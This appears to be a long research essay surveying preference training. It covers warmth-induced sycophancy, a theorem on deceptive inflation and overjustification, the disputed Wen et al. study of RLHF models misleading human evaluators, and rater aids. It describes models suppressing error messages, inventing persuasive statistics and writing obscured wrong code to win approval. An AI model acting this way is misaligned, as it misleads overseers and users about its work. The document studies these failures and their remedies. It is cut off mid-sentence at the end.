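Across five preference datasets, including PRISM and votes from Chatbot Arena, Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025) found in *HUMT DUMT* that the responses people preferred sounded less like a person on average. To score a response, they used an older language model, GPT-2, to compare how probable its opening is after "he said" or "she said" with how probable it is after "it said". "Hello!" gets a high score and a string of code gets a low one. By similar measures, the preferred responses were also less warm and more socially distant.

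The differences are small, about 4% in PRISM, where they were largest. For greetings, the preferred responses were slightly more human-like, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The datasets also can't isolate tone, because a response that opens with "No problem, I can help you with that!" often has pleasantries in place of information. In a separate study, the researchers trained a model to sound less human and had people compare it with the original on 500 prompts. The majority preferred the less human version for 40% of prompts and the original for 36%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who chose the less human version called it less wordy and more to the point. One objected to an AI implying that it was sorry, since it has no feelings. Others chose the original because it was friendly and engaging.

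These findings are compatible with the flattery experiments, in which people rewarded agreement but a friendly tone made no clear difference. They are harder to reconcile with the popularity of the enthusiastic experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, though the length and formatting of its answers may explain that. Also, most requests in these datasets weren't for comfort. A person who wants Docker installed on a server can reasonably prefer a different tone from someone who wants to write to a widow, so an average across both doesn't describe what either prefers.

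### The price of warmth

A user who wants warmth for its own sake may also get less accurate and more sycophantic answers. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models from 2024, including GPT-4o, on real chatbot conversations (1,617 of them, according to their 2025 preprint). A language model had first rewritten the replies to sound warmer, with the aim of keeping the content the same. The researchers then asked the original and warm versions factual questions on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

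| Questions | Extra errors after warmth training, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| As originally written | 7.4 |
| With a statement that the user is sad | 11.9 |
| With a wrong belief stated by the user | 11 |
| With a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The original models had error rates between 4% and 35%, depending on the task. According to a summary by the Oxford Internet Institute (2026), most models reply that coughing does not prevent a heart attack, while a warm model might call coughing "an interesting response" to one.

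Several checks suggest that warmth itself caused the rise in errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of broad knowledge and arithmetic, except for one small model on the knowledge test. Their answers were shorter, but after adjusting for length, their error rate was still 7.0 points higher. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style, the change in error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. The researchers acknowledge that the warm and cold rewrites may have differed in more than warmth. Telling two of the models to be warm, without any training, had a weaker and less consistent effect.

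The training used imitation and no preference reward, so the experiment doesn't show what raters like. It does cast doubt on the assumption that style can change while the claims stay the same. Someone can carefully rewrite a single response in a warmer style and keep its claims, but these models learned from warm responses with largely unchanged content and then made different claims on new questions. Ibrahim and colleagues had expected this because people who want to seem warm often soften hard truths, and a model trained on human writing may have learned the two habits together.

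For the proposed test, this means a developer can't always offer the same answer in a warmer voice. The choice may be between a colder model and a warmer one that gets 7 more questions wrong per 100. A lonely user could accept that trade when chatting about their day but refuse it when asking about medicine. The trade is worst when users say they are sad, which is when many would most want warmth.

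### Experts judging finished work

Professional work is the best case for treating presentation as part of the result, because clients pay for documents that people can use. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) collected tasks from experienced professionals at OpenAI's request, such as producing a spreadsheet or slide deck from a set of files. The experts graded work on 220 of these tasks from 44 occupations. They ranked unlabeled work from models and a human professional, and wrote down their reasons. Each comparison took more than an hour on average.

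Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best among the models of that time, with 47.6% of its work rated as good as or better than the human's. It stood out for aesthetics, such as document formatting and slide layout. OpenAI's GPT-5 stood out for accuracy, including following instructions and calculating correctly, and lost mainly because of formatting errors. The experts also cared about substance, since Claude's work most often lost because it had failed to follow instructions, but presentation counted for enough that the more accurate model did not win.

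More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares, an error that would bother any client. The researchers wrote a general prompt that told the model to check its work, including by looking at images of the finished pages. The black squares disappeared, serious formatting errors in PowerPoint files fell from 86% to 64%, and GPT-5's win rate in comparisons rose by 5 percentage points. The prompt also told the model to check for correctness and be less verbose, so better formatting may not account for the whole gain.

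An expert who has spent an hour with the source files can judge better than a chatbot user whether the figures are right. If that expert still prefers the cleaner layout, it is harder to dismiss the preference as a guess about accuracy. A layout without black squares is better whether or not the figures are right. However, pairs of experts agreed only 71% of the time, and they could sometimes guess from the style which model had produced the work. They also judged the work before anyone used it, so they could tell whether a deck was clear and accurate, but not whether the board that saw it made a sound decision.

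### Difficulties with the test

Outcomes depend partly on luck, so anyone applying the test would have to look at what usually follows from a tone across many cases. A user who followed blunt but correct advice and ended up in a quarrel may wish the tone had been softer, and a user whose reckless plan happened to succeed may remember the model's flattery fondly.

A chatbot's tone can also affect the judgment of the user who later rates it. In the live-chat experiment, people who had talked to the sycophantic model were surer that they were right and less willing to make amends. If one of them never apologized and lost a friend, they might blame the friend and still want the flattering model. The friend would probably give a different account, but people other than the user rarely get to rate the chatbot. Collecting feedback after the consequences are known would help only if the user can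 recognize the model's part in them.

Finally, some people would pass the test even though the tone does them no good. Many of those who protested in August 2025 had used GPT-4o for months, and OpenAI had publicly explained the sycophancy of the April version. Some may have known what they were getting and wanted it anyway. For them, warmth was an end in itself, and recording it in a preference reward would not mean treating a feeling as evidence of accuracy. Whether OpenAI should have kept supplying that warmth depends on the users' welfare, which their ratings don't measure.

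## When the rater cannot check the answer: a theorem and a disputed experiment

People can tell whether a chatbot's answer is warm, but raters often can't tell whether it is correct, because they can't see everything the model did. Researchers call this partial observability. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out mathematically what preference training does when raters see only some of what happened and have to guess the rest. The paper assumes a rater who cares only about getting a good result, so a taste for numbered steps or a confident tone can't explain anything that goes wrong.

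### What the rater sees and what training learns

Suppose an agent works on someone's computer and leaves a log. The session has a true return, G, which is the total reward for everything that happened, including whatever the log omits. The rater sees only the log. They form a belief about what may lie behind it, in the form of a probability for each possible course of events, and work out the return they should expect on average. They then choose between two sessions by comparing these estimates:

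P(session 1 preferred to session 2) = logistic( expected G given log 1 − expected G given log 2 )

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the rater's estimate in place of the real return. Ordinary preference training ignores the difference and credits each choice to the session itself. The return it learns for a session is therefore

G_obs(session) = the return the rater expects after seeing that session's log

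Lang and colleagues write J for the average true return of a policy and J_obs for its average G_obs. The developer wants a high J, but training maximizes J_obs. The two can differ in either direction:

overestimation error = G_obs − G, or 0 if that is negative

underestimation error = G − G_obs, or 0 if that is negative

Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two kinds of bad behavior. Both definitions compare a policy with the one that is really best, and neither requires the model to intend anything. A policy shows deceptive inflation if its average overestimation error and its J_obs are both higher than the best policy's, so it misleads the rater more and looks better. A policy shows overjustification if its average underestimation error and its J are both lower than the best policy's, so it gives up real value while correcting the rater's doubts. They compare overjustification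 to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting on the details of last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next.

### An installation with no error message

The numbers in this example are invented. A school asks an agent to install its bus-booking program. The installation works half the time, whatever the agent does. Normally the report shows any errors and is otherwise empty, but the agent can also suppress error messages or print a long log that proves the program works.

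A working program is worth 1, or 0.9 if somebody has to read the long log. A failure with a visible error is worth 0.1 because the school at least knows what to fix. A silent failure is worth 0.

A rater who sees an empty report believes there is a 60% chance that the program works and a 40% chance that the agent hid a failure. The rater therefore scores every empty report 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, so a silent failure gets 0.6 although its true value is 0. The rater prefers a silent failure to a failure that shows its error about 62% of the time, and to a real success with an empty report half the time.

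| What the agent does | True average return (J) | Learned average return (J_obs) | Average overestimation | Average underestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports normally | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Suppresses errors | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Prints the long log | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

Reporting normally is best for the school, but training favors suppressing errors. Suppressing them is deceptive inflation because it raises both overestimation, from 0 to 0.30, and J_obs.

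A more suspicious rater doesn't solve the problem. If the rater thinks an empty report has only a 40% chance of meaning success, suppressing errors scores 0.40, reporting normally scores 0.25, and the long log scores highest at 0.50. Choosing the long log is overjustification, because the agent gives up 0.05 of real return to avoid the rater's doubts. Normal reporting never scores highest, however much or little the rater trusts an empty report. It beats suppression only if the rater puts the chance of success below 10%, and the long log then scores much higher than either.

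The paper's examples are similar. In the first, an agent installs graphics software, and in the second, a Python package. Lang and colleagues calculated the level of trust at which the agent should change its behavior, then trained agents on the choices of simulated raters. The trained agents changed their behavior at the predicted level in the first example, and did so with four exceptions in the second.

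Something like overjustification also occurs in chat. The one-line answer to the bus problem was correct, but a rater who distrusts bare answers would underrate it. Training on such choices makes a model add steps that the reader doesn't need, even if no rater enjoys reading them. Some of the preference for length in the earlier studies may come from this distrust.

### What the theorem proves

Lang and colleagues' main theorem applies when training favors a policy that is not truly the best, and the truly best policy is not also among those it favors. The favored policy must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with the best one.

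The result follows from the definitions in a few lines. For any policy,

J_obs − J = average overestimation − average underestimation

The favored policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the best policy, so the left side is larger for it. The right side can only be larger if overestimation is higher or underestimation is lower. Higher overestimation together with the higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and lower underestimation together with the lower J is overjustification.

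Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, restate the result as a lower bound in which J_obs − J must be larger for the favored policy by at least its loss in true return. In the installation example, suppressing errors lowers the true return by 0.05 and raises J_obs − J by 0.30.

The theorem assumes that a given course of events always produces the same log, though different events may produce identical logs. It also assumes that training has unlimited comparisons, that the agent sees everything that happens, including what it hides from the rater, and that raters choose by the formula above. Lang and colleagues admit that the formula is unrealistic, but they consider it optimistic and expect real raters to cause problems at least as bad. The rater's belief can be arbitrarily unreasonable, as long as it is fixed in advance.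 If the rater reasons perfectly and knows exactly how the agent behaves, J_obs equals J and the problem disappears.

Replacing the reward model with direct training on pairs doesn't help, because the same estimates produce the choices.

The theorem classifies any harm that occurs, but it doesn't prove that training will favor the wrong policy in any particular case. If raters can see enough, there may be no harm.

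Developers could try to correct for what raters can't see by modeling the raters' beliefs. In four small simulated tests, Lang and colleagues gave the learning method the rater's exact beliefs. It found the best policy in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, the rater's choices didn't contain the information the method needed. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppresses errors, so no rater's choices can show which is worse.

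*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops the idea with an older example, a simulated robot hand that people trained by watching videos. These raters sometimes praised the hand for grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball. If developers knew what the raters believed, they could credit the praise to grasping the ball, as the raters intended. But developers would have to find out what each rater believed, and for a long computer session even the rater may have no definite belief about what happened.

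### Three minutes to read, ten to test a program

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this kind of failure with human evaluators. They distinguish whether an output is correct, whether a person approves it, and the training reward, which is meant to approximate human approval. A model can game the training reward in a way that people notice at once. An earlier summarizer, for instance, earned a high automatic score with summaries that people could barely read. Wen and colleagues tested whether a model would also learn to get people to approve its wrong outputs.

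Their reading task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens. The model had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. The programming task used problems from a collection called APPS. The model had to write a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all of the problem's tests, 34 on average.

In each case, the team first trained a small language model to imitate good examples, then trained it further against a reward. For reading, they tried two reward models, one trained to imitate people's judgments of such arguments and a general one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a third, so for programming they used an automatic check, chosen because it was about as lax as the raters. A pilot study had found that people checked a program with about 2.4 simple tests, so the reward was 1 if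 the program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. This reward agreed with human judgments nearly as well as people agreed with each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and 10 students who knew Python. They judged outputs from before and after the reward training without knowing which was which, and earned more for judging correctly. The readers had three minutes with a passage that would take roughly 15 minutes to read in full. The students had ten minutes and could run their own tests.

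| Training reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Judgments that were wrong | Wrong outputs that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper on reward and behavior, cites figures from the study that show a 1.8-point drop with the general reward model.

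The last column compares only questions that the model got wrong both before and after, probably about 100 in each setting. In the reading task with the task-specific reward, people ended up doing worse than chance.

Carelessness doesn't explain the result. Readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests. The result also wasn't due to a few gullible people, since between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more mistakes on the later outputs. However, the programming result comes from only ten people and is barely statistically significant.

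The reading model invented evidence both before and after training, but the later inventions were more convincing. In one case it backed a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. The trained model also defended the same answer throughout an argument, whereas the earlier model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other.

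Wrong programs became harder to follow, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied more on running tests. In one example, the earlier program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set. The later program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set.

Training for approval had made wrong answers persuasive. Wen and colleagues also trained models with a verifiable reward, given only for correct outputs. Correctness rose, and the share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose much less. On the reading task, this reward did not improve the explanations. Even correct answers were poorly explained, and evaluators often said they were unsure.

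### What the reward model had not read

Wen and colleagues presented their results as the product of "standard, innocuous practices", and other researchers took them that way. *The Policy Cliff* called the study a "powerful, real-world demonstration" of its own theory. In December 2025, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, argued that the training setup was not standard. The three had wanted to build on the study, but when they reran its code, the trained reading model gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others.

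Judging by the code, the reason may be that the reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but never the story. It could judge whether an argument sounded right but could not check it. An appendix to the original paper lists these inputs without the story. But it also omits the story from the language model's inputs, although the language model received part of it, so readers could hardly have concluded from the appendix that the reward model never saw the story.

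The code cut each story to 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, and it judged that 86 to 88% of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer the question. A model given only the shortened story can seldom do better than guess and then defend the guess, and the reward model couldn't penalize it for inventing a quotation.

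For the general reward model, Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original pattern, in which the reward rose while accuracy slipped. They then gave both models the full story, which required replacing the original language model with a newer one, Llama 3.1, that could handle such long texts. They also had Llama 3.1 reason before answering and rewrote the prompts to describe a checker that marks which quotations match the story word for word. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

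Another run kept the newer model and the new prompts but again gave the language model shortened stories and the reward model no story.

| Run | Story given to the language model | Story given to the reward model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original setup | First 482 tokens | None | Reward up, accuracy slightly down |
| Newer model and prompts | First 482 tokens | None | Accuracy near chance, no fall |
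| Newer model and prompts | Full | Full | Accuracy up from 49% to 72% |

The difference between the second and third runs is strong evidence that access to the story produced most of the gain in accuracy. It is less clear what stopped the gaming. Chandna and colleagues attribute the gaming entirely to the missing information, but the gaming had already disappeared in the second run, when the information was still missing. The newer model or the new prompts must have made some difference, but the team didn't test them separately.

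They also count a run as gaming only if accuracy falls while the reward rises. A run where the reward rose while accuracy stayed near chance would still be gaming in the wider sense. The human results in the original study were mostly of this kind, with higher approval and little change in correctness.

The critique's authors acknowledge other limits. They reran only one of the three settings, since each long run took eight high-end processors about three days, and they had no human evaluators. For programming, they found that the code cut off 30 to 35% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. This could have encouraged dense programs, but the authors would be somewhat surprised if it explained most of the effect. They don't dispute that training on human feedback can reward misleading people, and note that it has happened in products that learned from users' ratings.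 They conclude that the reported effects are probably much too large to represent normal training.

### The reply

The December 1, 2025 version of the critique includes a response from the original team. They say they deliberately built the flaws into the reward models to imitate flawed human supervision, and they describe the study as a "model organism", an artificial case that researchers create to study a problem. They add that they did not intend the model to deceive people. They never instructed it to mislead, trained it on misleading examples or explicitly rewarded deception, and the human evaluators differed enough from the reward models that success against one did not guarantee success against the other.

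They also defend the setup as realistic. They argue that people with little time can't check every argument against a long text, and that withholding the text from the reward model simulates this, as in earlier research where the judges couldn't read the story either. They defend shortening the stories on the grounds that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs and many companies lack the computing power to avoid it.

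The reply is right about the instructions. A developer who uses a weak reward model and gets persuasive nonsense has not asked for it, and it would be odd to call every gameable reward intentional. But the original paper claimed to study ordinary practice, so its readers would not have expected a model organism. The comparison with hurried people is also imperfect, because even in three minutes the study's evaluators could search the story for a name or a suspicious quotation, while the reward model could not search it at all. Chandna and colleagues add that the judges in the earlier research had help, such as a debate between two sides and a tool that verified quotations.

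The argument about hurried raters also can't justify shortening the story for the language model, which then has to answer questions about a text it hasn't read in full. A rater's lack of time is only a reason to limit what the rater sees. Still, learning from the shortened stories may have been possible. The model that Wen and colleagues rewarded for correct answers did improve, so if it used the same stories, it must have found useful clues in them or in the questions.

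Fluri has since co-written *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026), which argues that many studies of humanlike misbehavior in AI need stronger evidence before they can support critical safety decisions.

### Who had the evidence

The critique does not undermine the measurements of human judgment. People with the passage in front of them accepted 65 to 70% of the wrong answers the model gave after training, compared with 41 to 47% of those it gave before. The dispute is about how typical that training was. The experiment therefore provides good evidence that hurried readers are weak judges of answers, but much less evidence of how often developers' usual methods exploit that weakness.

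The corrected run bears more directly on whether preference rewards can reward results. Its reward came from a general reward model, which learns from people's preferences, and no program checked the answers against a key during training. When that model was given the story and prompted to judge correctness, training for a higher score from it made the answers more accurate. So what the judge can check matters a great deal, and a preference reward doesn't have to favor the persuasive answer over the right one. But the run also had marked quotations and a newer model, so it doesn't show that giving hurried human raters a long document would be enough.

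Other work suggests that approval and honesty can diverge in different circumstances. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. On a benchmark called Marketplace, it also increased empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and true but misleading statements. However, these measures of language and satisfaction can't replace a count of the wrong answers that people accept.

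The reading experiment doesn't test the theorem of Lang and colleagues, although people often mention the two together. In the theorem, the agent knows what happened and the rater doesn't. In the original experiment, neither the language model nor the reward model had enough of the story, so the language model was giving confident answers without most of the information it needed. In the corrected run, both had the whole story. The programming task comes closer to the theorem, since the model could read most of the problems in full while its reward depended on two easy tests. A proper test for reading would give the whole story to the language model but not to the reward model, then check whether the language model used it to answer correctly or to argue more convincingly for whatever answer the reward model already favored. Neither team reports such a run.

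## Instructions and tools that help raters judge correctness

Chandna and colleagues changed what an automatic judge could see, and training then made the answers more accurate. With human raters, developers can rewrite the instructions, show raters evidence, hire different people, ask raters for more than a choice between answers, or wait until an answer's consequences are known. The results are hard to compare, partly because companies publish so little. Lambert notes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with both its full human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it.

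### What raters are told

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. OpenAI told them to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing the training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in most tasks during the final evaluation. Even in that evaluation, a less truthful response could win if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not in a high-stakes domain such as medical or legal advice.

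Suppose a teacher asks for a plan for the school trip. One reply gives a full timetable but invents a rule about where buses may park, while the other gives correct but sparse advice. A rater following the training instructions picks the timetable. In the evaluation, the choice depends on whether the rater thinks the invented rule makes that reply only slightly less truthful. So raters can choose a false answer because of their instructions, even if length and tone don't influence them.

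OpenAI was looking for ways to put truthfulness first during training as well, for example by having the model refuse some requests. Ouyang and colleagues worried that the model might then refuse harmless ones.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) includes a newer guideline, which Nvidia used with raters hired through Scale AI. The guideline puts following instructions first, then correctness, formatting and clarity. Raters should search the internet when they are unsure of a fact. A format the user asked for counts as an instruction, so a requested checklist matters more than unrequested bold type.

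Raters also record how strong their preference is, and the guideline ties this partly to correctness.

| Recorded strength | When to use it |
|---|---|
| Slightly better (1) | Both answers are equally correct and follow instructions equally well, with minor differences in clarity or layout |
| Better (2) | One answer is clearly better, but the other is still appropriate |
| Much better (3) | One answer is correct and the other is not, or there are major differences in readability |

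This can give more influence to raters who notice an error. In the invented example from the two-weight model, 53 of 100 raters preferred a polished wrong answer to a plain correct one. Under the guideline, raters who miss the error see only a difference in presentation and should record 1. The 47 who notice it should record 3. One of the training methods that Wang and colleagues tested multiplies the usual Bradley-Terry loss by the recorded strength, m:

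−m × log logistic( r(chosen) − r(rejected) )

The correct answer now has a weight of 47 × 3 = 141, against 53 for the wrong one. The scores that best fit this pair alone give the correct answer a 73% chance of winning, although most raters chose the wrong one.

However, Nvidia combined the ratings before training. Most pairs had three to five raters, and the team averaged only the three most similar ratings to limit the effect of outliers. If two raters notice an error and record 3 for the correct answer, while three miss it and record 1 for the wrong one, this method keeps only the ratings from the three who missed it. This method and the removal of unclear pairs raised agreement between raters from 0.49 to 0.88, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The increase doesn't show that the remaining ratings were more accurate, because discarding careful raters' ratings can also raise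 agreement.

Wang and colleagues tested their reward models on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons, but didn't compare the labels themselves with known answers. Weighting by strength raised the overall score from 91.5 to 92.7. In the reasoning category, which contrasts correct and incorrect math and code, it lowered the score from 97.9 to 96.0. When training started from a model that already predicted helpfulness scores, weighting raised the reasoning score from 95.4 to 96.7. These mixed results are weak evidence that recording strength helps a reward model recognize correct answers.

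The guideline also tells raters to penalize unnecessary length and to choose the shorter of two otherwise equal answers. But the best language model that Nvidia trained with the resulting reward wrote answers 27% longer than the model it started from. The guideline may have contributed by treating incomplete answers as less correct. The longer answers did much better on a test that adjusts for length, although another language model judged that test.

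Teaching raters to apply new instructions is expensive, even though rewriting the instructions costs little. Lambert estimates that a small contract for preference data costs about $500,000 and might run for six weeks. Developers expect to discard more of the early batches than of later ones, while they and the vendor are still working out what they want.

### What raters see

Looking up every fact takes time, so some developers have the model supply evidence with its answer. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained WebGPT to search the web and quote passages supporting its answers. Raters could then compare claims with the quotations instead of researching each question themselves. Sparrow, a dialogue system from DeepMind, showed raters a passage from a web page beside some of its factual answers.

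A quotation makes the rater's job easier by letting them check whether the passage supports a claim instead of whether the claim is true. But a passage can support a false claim, since the source may be wrong or the model may have quoted the only page that supports the claim. A quotation may also support only part of the answer. If Response A to the bus problem had cited a coach company's page to show that its buses have 48 seats, the citation would have been accurate, but the answer would still have been 3.

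Raters may also trust a citation without reading it. The citation then works like the numbered steps, as a sign of care that a model can add to any answer. Suppose an unread citation adds 0.6 to a response's score, while one that the rater reads and finds irrelevant subtracts 1.0. Adding irrelevant citations then raises the score on average if raters read fewer than 37.5% of them. A developer could measure how often raters read citations by planting some that don't support the claim.

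Another approach is to have a second model look for mistakes. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT at OpenAI to write critiques of code. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. That figure also measures preference, so it could partly reflect how the critiques were written. CriticGPT also caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code, which is more persuasive evidence.

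The critics also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had called "flawless". Most of these tasks didn't involve code, although the critics had been trained on code. This is direct evidence that raters doing ordinary ratings had missed errors a tool could find, but the number found doesn't show how many remained.

Critic models sometimes report bugs that don't exist, which can lead people to reject correct work. McAleese and colleagues found that contractors working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone but reported fewer imaginary ones.

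Whether a critic improves the labels depends on how many of the answers are wrong. Suppose, using invented rates, that raters working alone catch 40% of wrong answers and never reject a correct one. With a critic, they catch 80% but also reject 10% of correct answers.

| Wrong answers per 100 | Mistaken labels without a critic | Mistaken labels with a critic |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 24 | 14 |
| 20 | 12 | 12 |
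| 5 | 3 | 10.5 |

The same critic greatly helps with a weak model but does harm with a strong one. To remain useful as models improve, critics need to raise fewer false alarms.

OpenAI trained the critics with RLHF too, so their reward depended on people's judgments of critiques. If those people couldn't tell a real bug from a plausible but false one, training could have made false alarms more convincing. Raters can often check whether a bug is real by running the program, but they can't test a critique of a historical argument that way.

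Wang and colleagues suggest that the explanations some reward models give for their choices could help human evaluators, but they did not test whether the explanations made people more accurate. Their models that explain scored at most 88.4 on RewardBench, compared with 94.1 for their best model that only gives a score, so raters would be getting advice from a less accurate model. An explanation can also take hundreds of tokens to generate, whereas a score takes about as much computation as a single token.

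### Who rates

For InstructGPT, OpenAI chose contractors partly by how often they agreed with its researchers. The rough cutoff was 75%, both for ranking responses and for spotting sensitive content. This screening removes some people who don't understand the task, but it can't correct for mistakes or tastes the researchers share.

The experts in MultiPref favored long answers almost as much as non-experts did, although experts should be better at recognizing correct answers in their own field. The experts in GDPval spent over an hour on each comparison on average and still often disagreed. Agreement is a poor substitute for correctness, since experts can disagree about two acceptable slide decks and laypeople can all miss the same error.

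The time required is easier to estimate. Nvidia's dataset has 7,118 pairs. If three experts had each spent an hour on every pair, the work would have taken more than 21,000 hours, or over ten years for one person working full time.

A cheaper option is to let raters skip what they can't judge. Nvidia allowed this, and fewer than 10% of pairs ended up with fewer than three usable ratings. In December 2024, TechCrunch reported that contractors rating Google's Gemini model could no longer skip prompts outside their expertise. They were to rate the parts they understood and note that they lacked the knowledge for the rest. In an answer about a rare disease, the parts a layperson understands may be mostly the layout and the tone.

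Developers can also remove unreliable raters afterwards. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many ratings don't record a stable preference. In the PRISM dataset, one participant gave the same reply to "Hello" a score of 10, then 50, then 100. The paper takes this as a sign that the person had no real opinion of the reply. But PRISM participants usually saw several answers to an opening message, so the score may also have depended on the other answers shown.

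A test of filtering out inconsistent raters used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were, from 0 to 100. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to nearly the same request in different words. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

The more consistent half of the raters also gave harm scores that were 13.2 points higher on average than the other half's. The abstract describes this as the shift caused by filtering, but the experiments section reports it as a gap between the two halves. If both halves gave the same number of ratings, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points.

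Random carelessness would not produce a gap in one direction, so Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that averaging over more raters won't remove the problem. But part of the gap may come from the scale, because someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

These labels concern harm, for which the dataset has no answer key, so the filtered verdicts are different but not demonstrably better. Consistency is also a weak test for whether raters are judging style, because a rater who always picks the answer with more bold type would pass. The authors acknowledge a similar limit, that a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" would pass too. They leave open whether filtering improves reward models.

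The main drawback is that raters have to see some items twice. Developers can't easily avoid this by screening people in advance, because demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency.

### What raters record

Under the InstructGPT instructions, raters had to weigh truthfulness against helpfulness and give one ranking. Developers can instead ask raters about one quality at a time. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic had crowdworkers choose the more helpful response in some tasks and the more harmless one in others. Raters then don't have to make the trade-off, but the developer still does when combining the two sets of data.

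Before comparing two responses, Nvidia's raters scored each from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. With separate scores, a developer could in principle reward correctness without rewarding verbosity. A user of the reward model can also see whether a response scored well because it was correct or because it was easy to follow.

The separate scores did not produce a more accurate reward model. A model trained on all five scores got 92.4 on RewardBench overall and 95.1 on reasoning, while one trained on helpfulness alone got 93.0 and 95.8. The five-score model even had an advantage, because Wang and colleagues tuned the weights for combining its scores on RewardBench itself. The raters may have considered correctness when they judged helpfulness, in which case the separate correctness score added little.

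Asking about correctness in a separate question also doesn't guarantee that raters will judge it separately. Hosking and colleagues found that crowd workers marked irrelevant responses as less factual. A rater who likes an answer's layout may likewise give it an extra point for correctness, and the developer would then reward style as if it were correctness.

Comparisons capture some differences that the scores miss. When two responses had the same helpfulness score, Nvidia's raters still jointly favored one of them 45.5% of the time. Some of these preferences may reflect small differences in accuracy, and others probably reflect style, which the guideline lets raters consider when answers are equally correct.

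Raters also wrote down why they preferred a response. A language model classified 61.4% of these explanations as discussing correctness or completeness, and only 5.9% as mentioning qualities such as politeness, humor or persuasiveness. Wang and colleagues take the low second figure as a sign that their guidance kept raters focused on substance. But the 5.9% excludes good writing, which 38.0% of explanations mentioned, and good structure, which 13.5% mentioned. Raters may also leave out what influenced them, especially if the guidance has made clear which reasons are acceptable.

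Wang and colleagues then trained reward models to write such explanations before choosing. These models scored 88.1 overall, compared with 90.0 for a similar model that learned only which response was preferred. The drop was largest in reasoning, from 90.9 to 84.9. The dataset was small and the explanations followed no fixed form, so better explanations might have helped. Lai and colleagues got better results by rewarding graders for sound reasons, but another model had written many of the reasons they used.

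Written reasons may be more useful for checking the raters. If someone writes that Response A is correct because 145 divided by 48 is about 3, a reviewer can see the mistake, which a bare vote for A would have hidden. Reviewing the reasons takes more time, and the explanations here averaged nearly 500 characters.

### When raters judge

All of these raters judged a response before anyone had acted on it. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) instead showed the rater a simulation of what happened next, a method they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation.

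In the main test, a simulated customer asks a shop's chatbot for a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. Only the chatbot can see the features of the three products on offer. With immediate feedback, the rater judges the conversation alone. With hindsight, the customer decides what to buy and learns whether it has the feature before the rater judges. A chatbot that falsely promises 8K resolution can get a good rating with immediate feedback but will probably get a poor one with hindsight.

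The method replaces the rater's guess about the future with a simulated outcome that the chatbot's claims can't alter. The simulator may be wrong about the television, but the chatbot's confidence can't cause the error. In the experiment, even a much smaller simulator produced most of the benefit.

The paper also calculates how much a rater can miss by seeing only the first N steps of what follows. If each step counts γ times as much as the one before, the unseen steps can change the difference between two outcomes by at most

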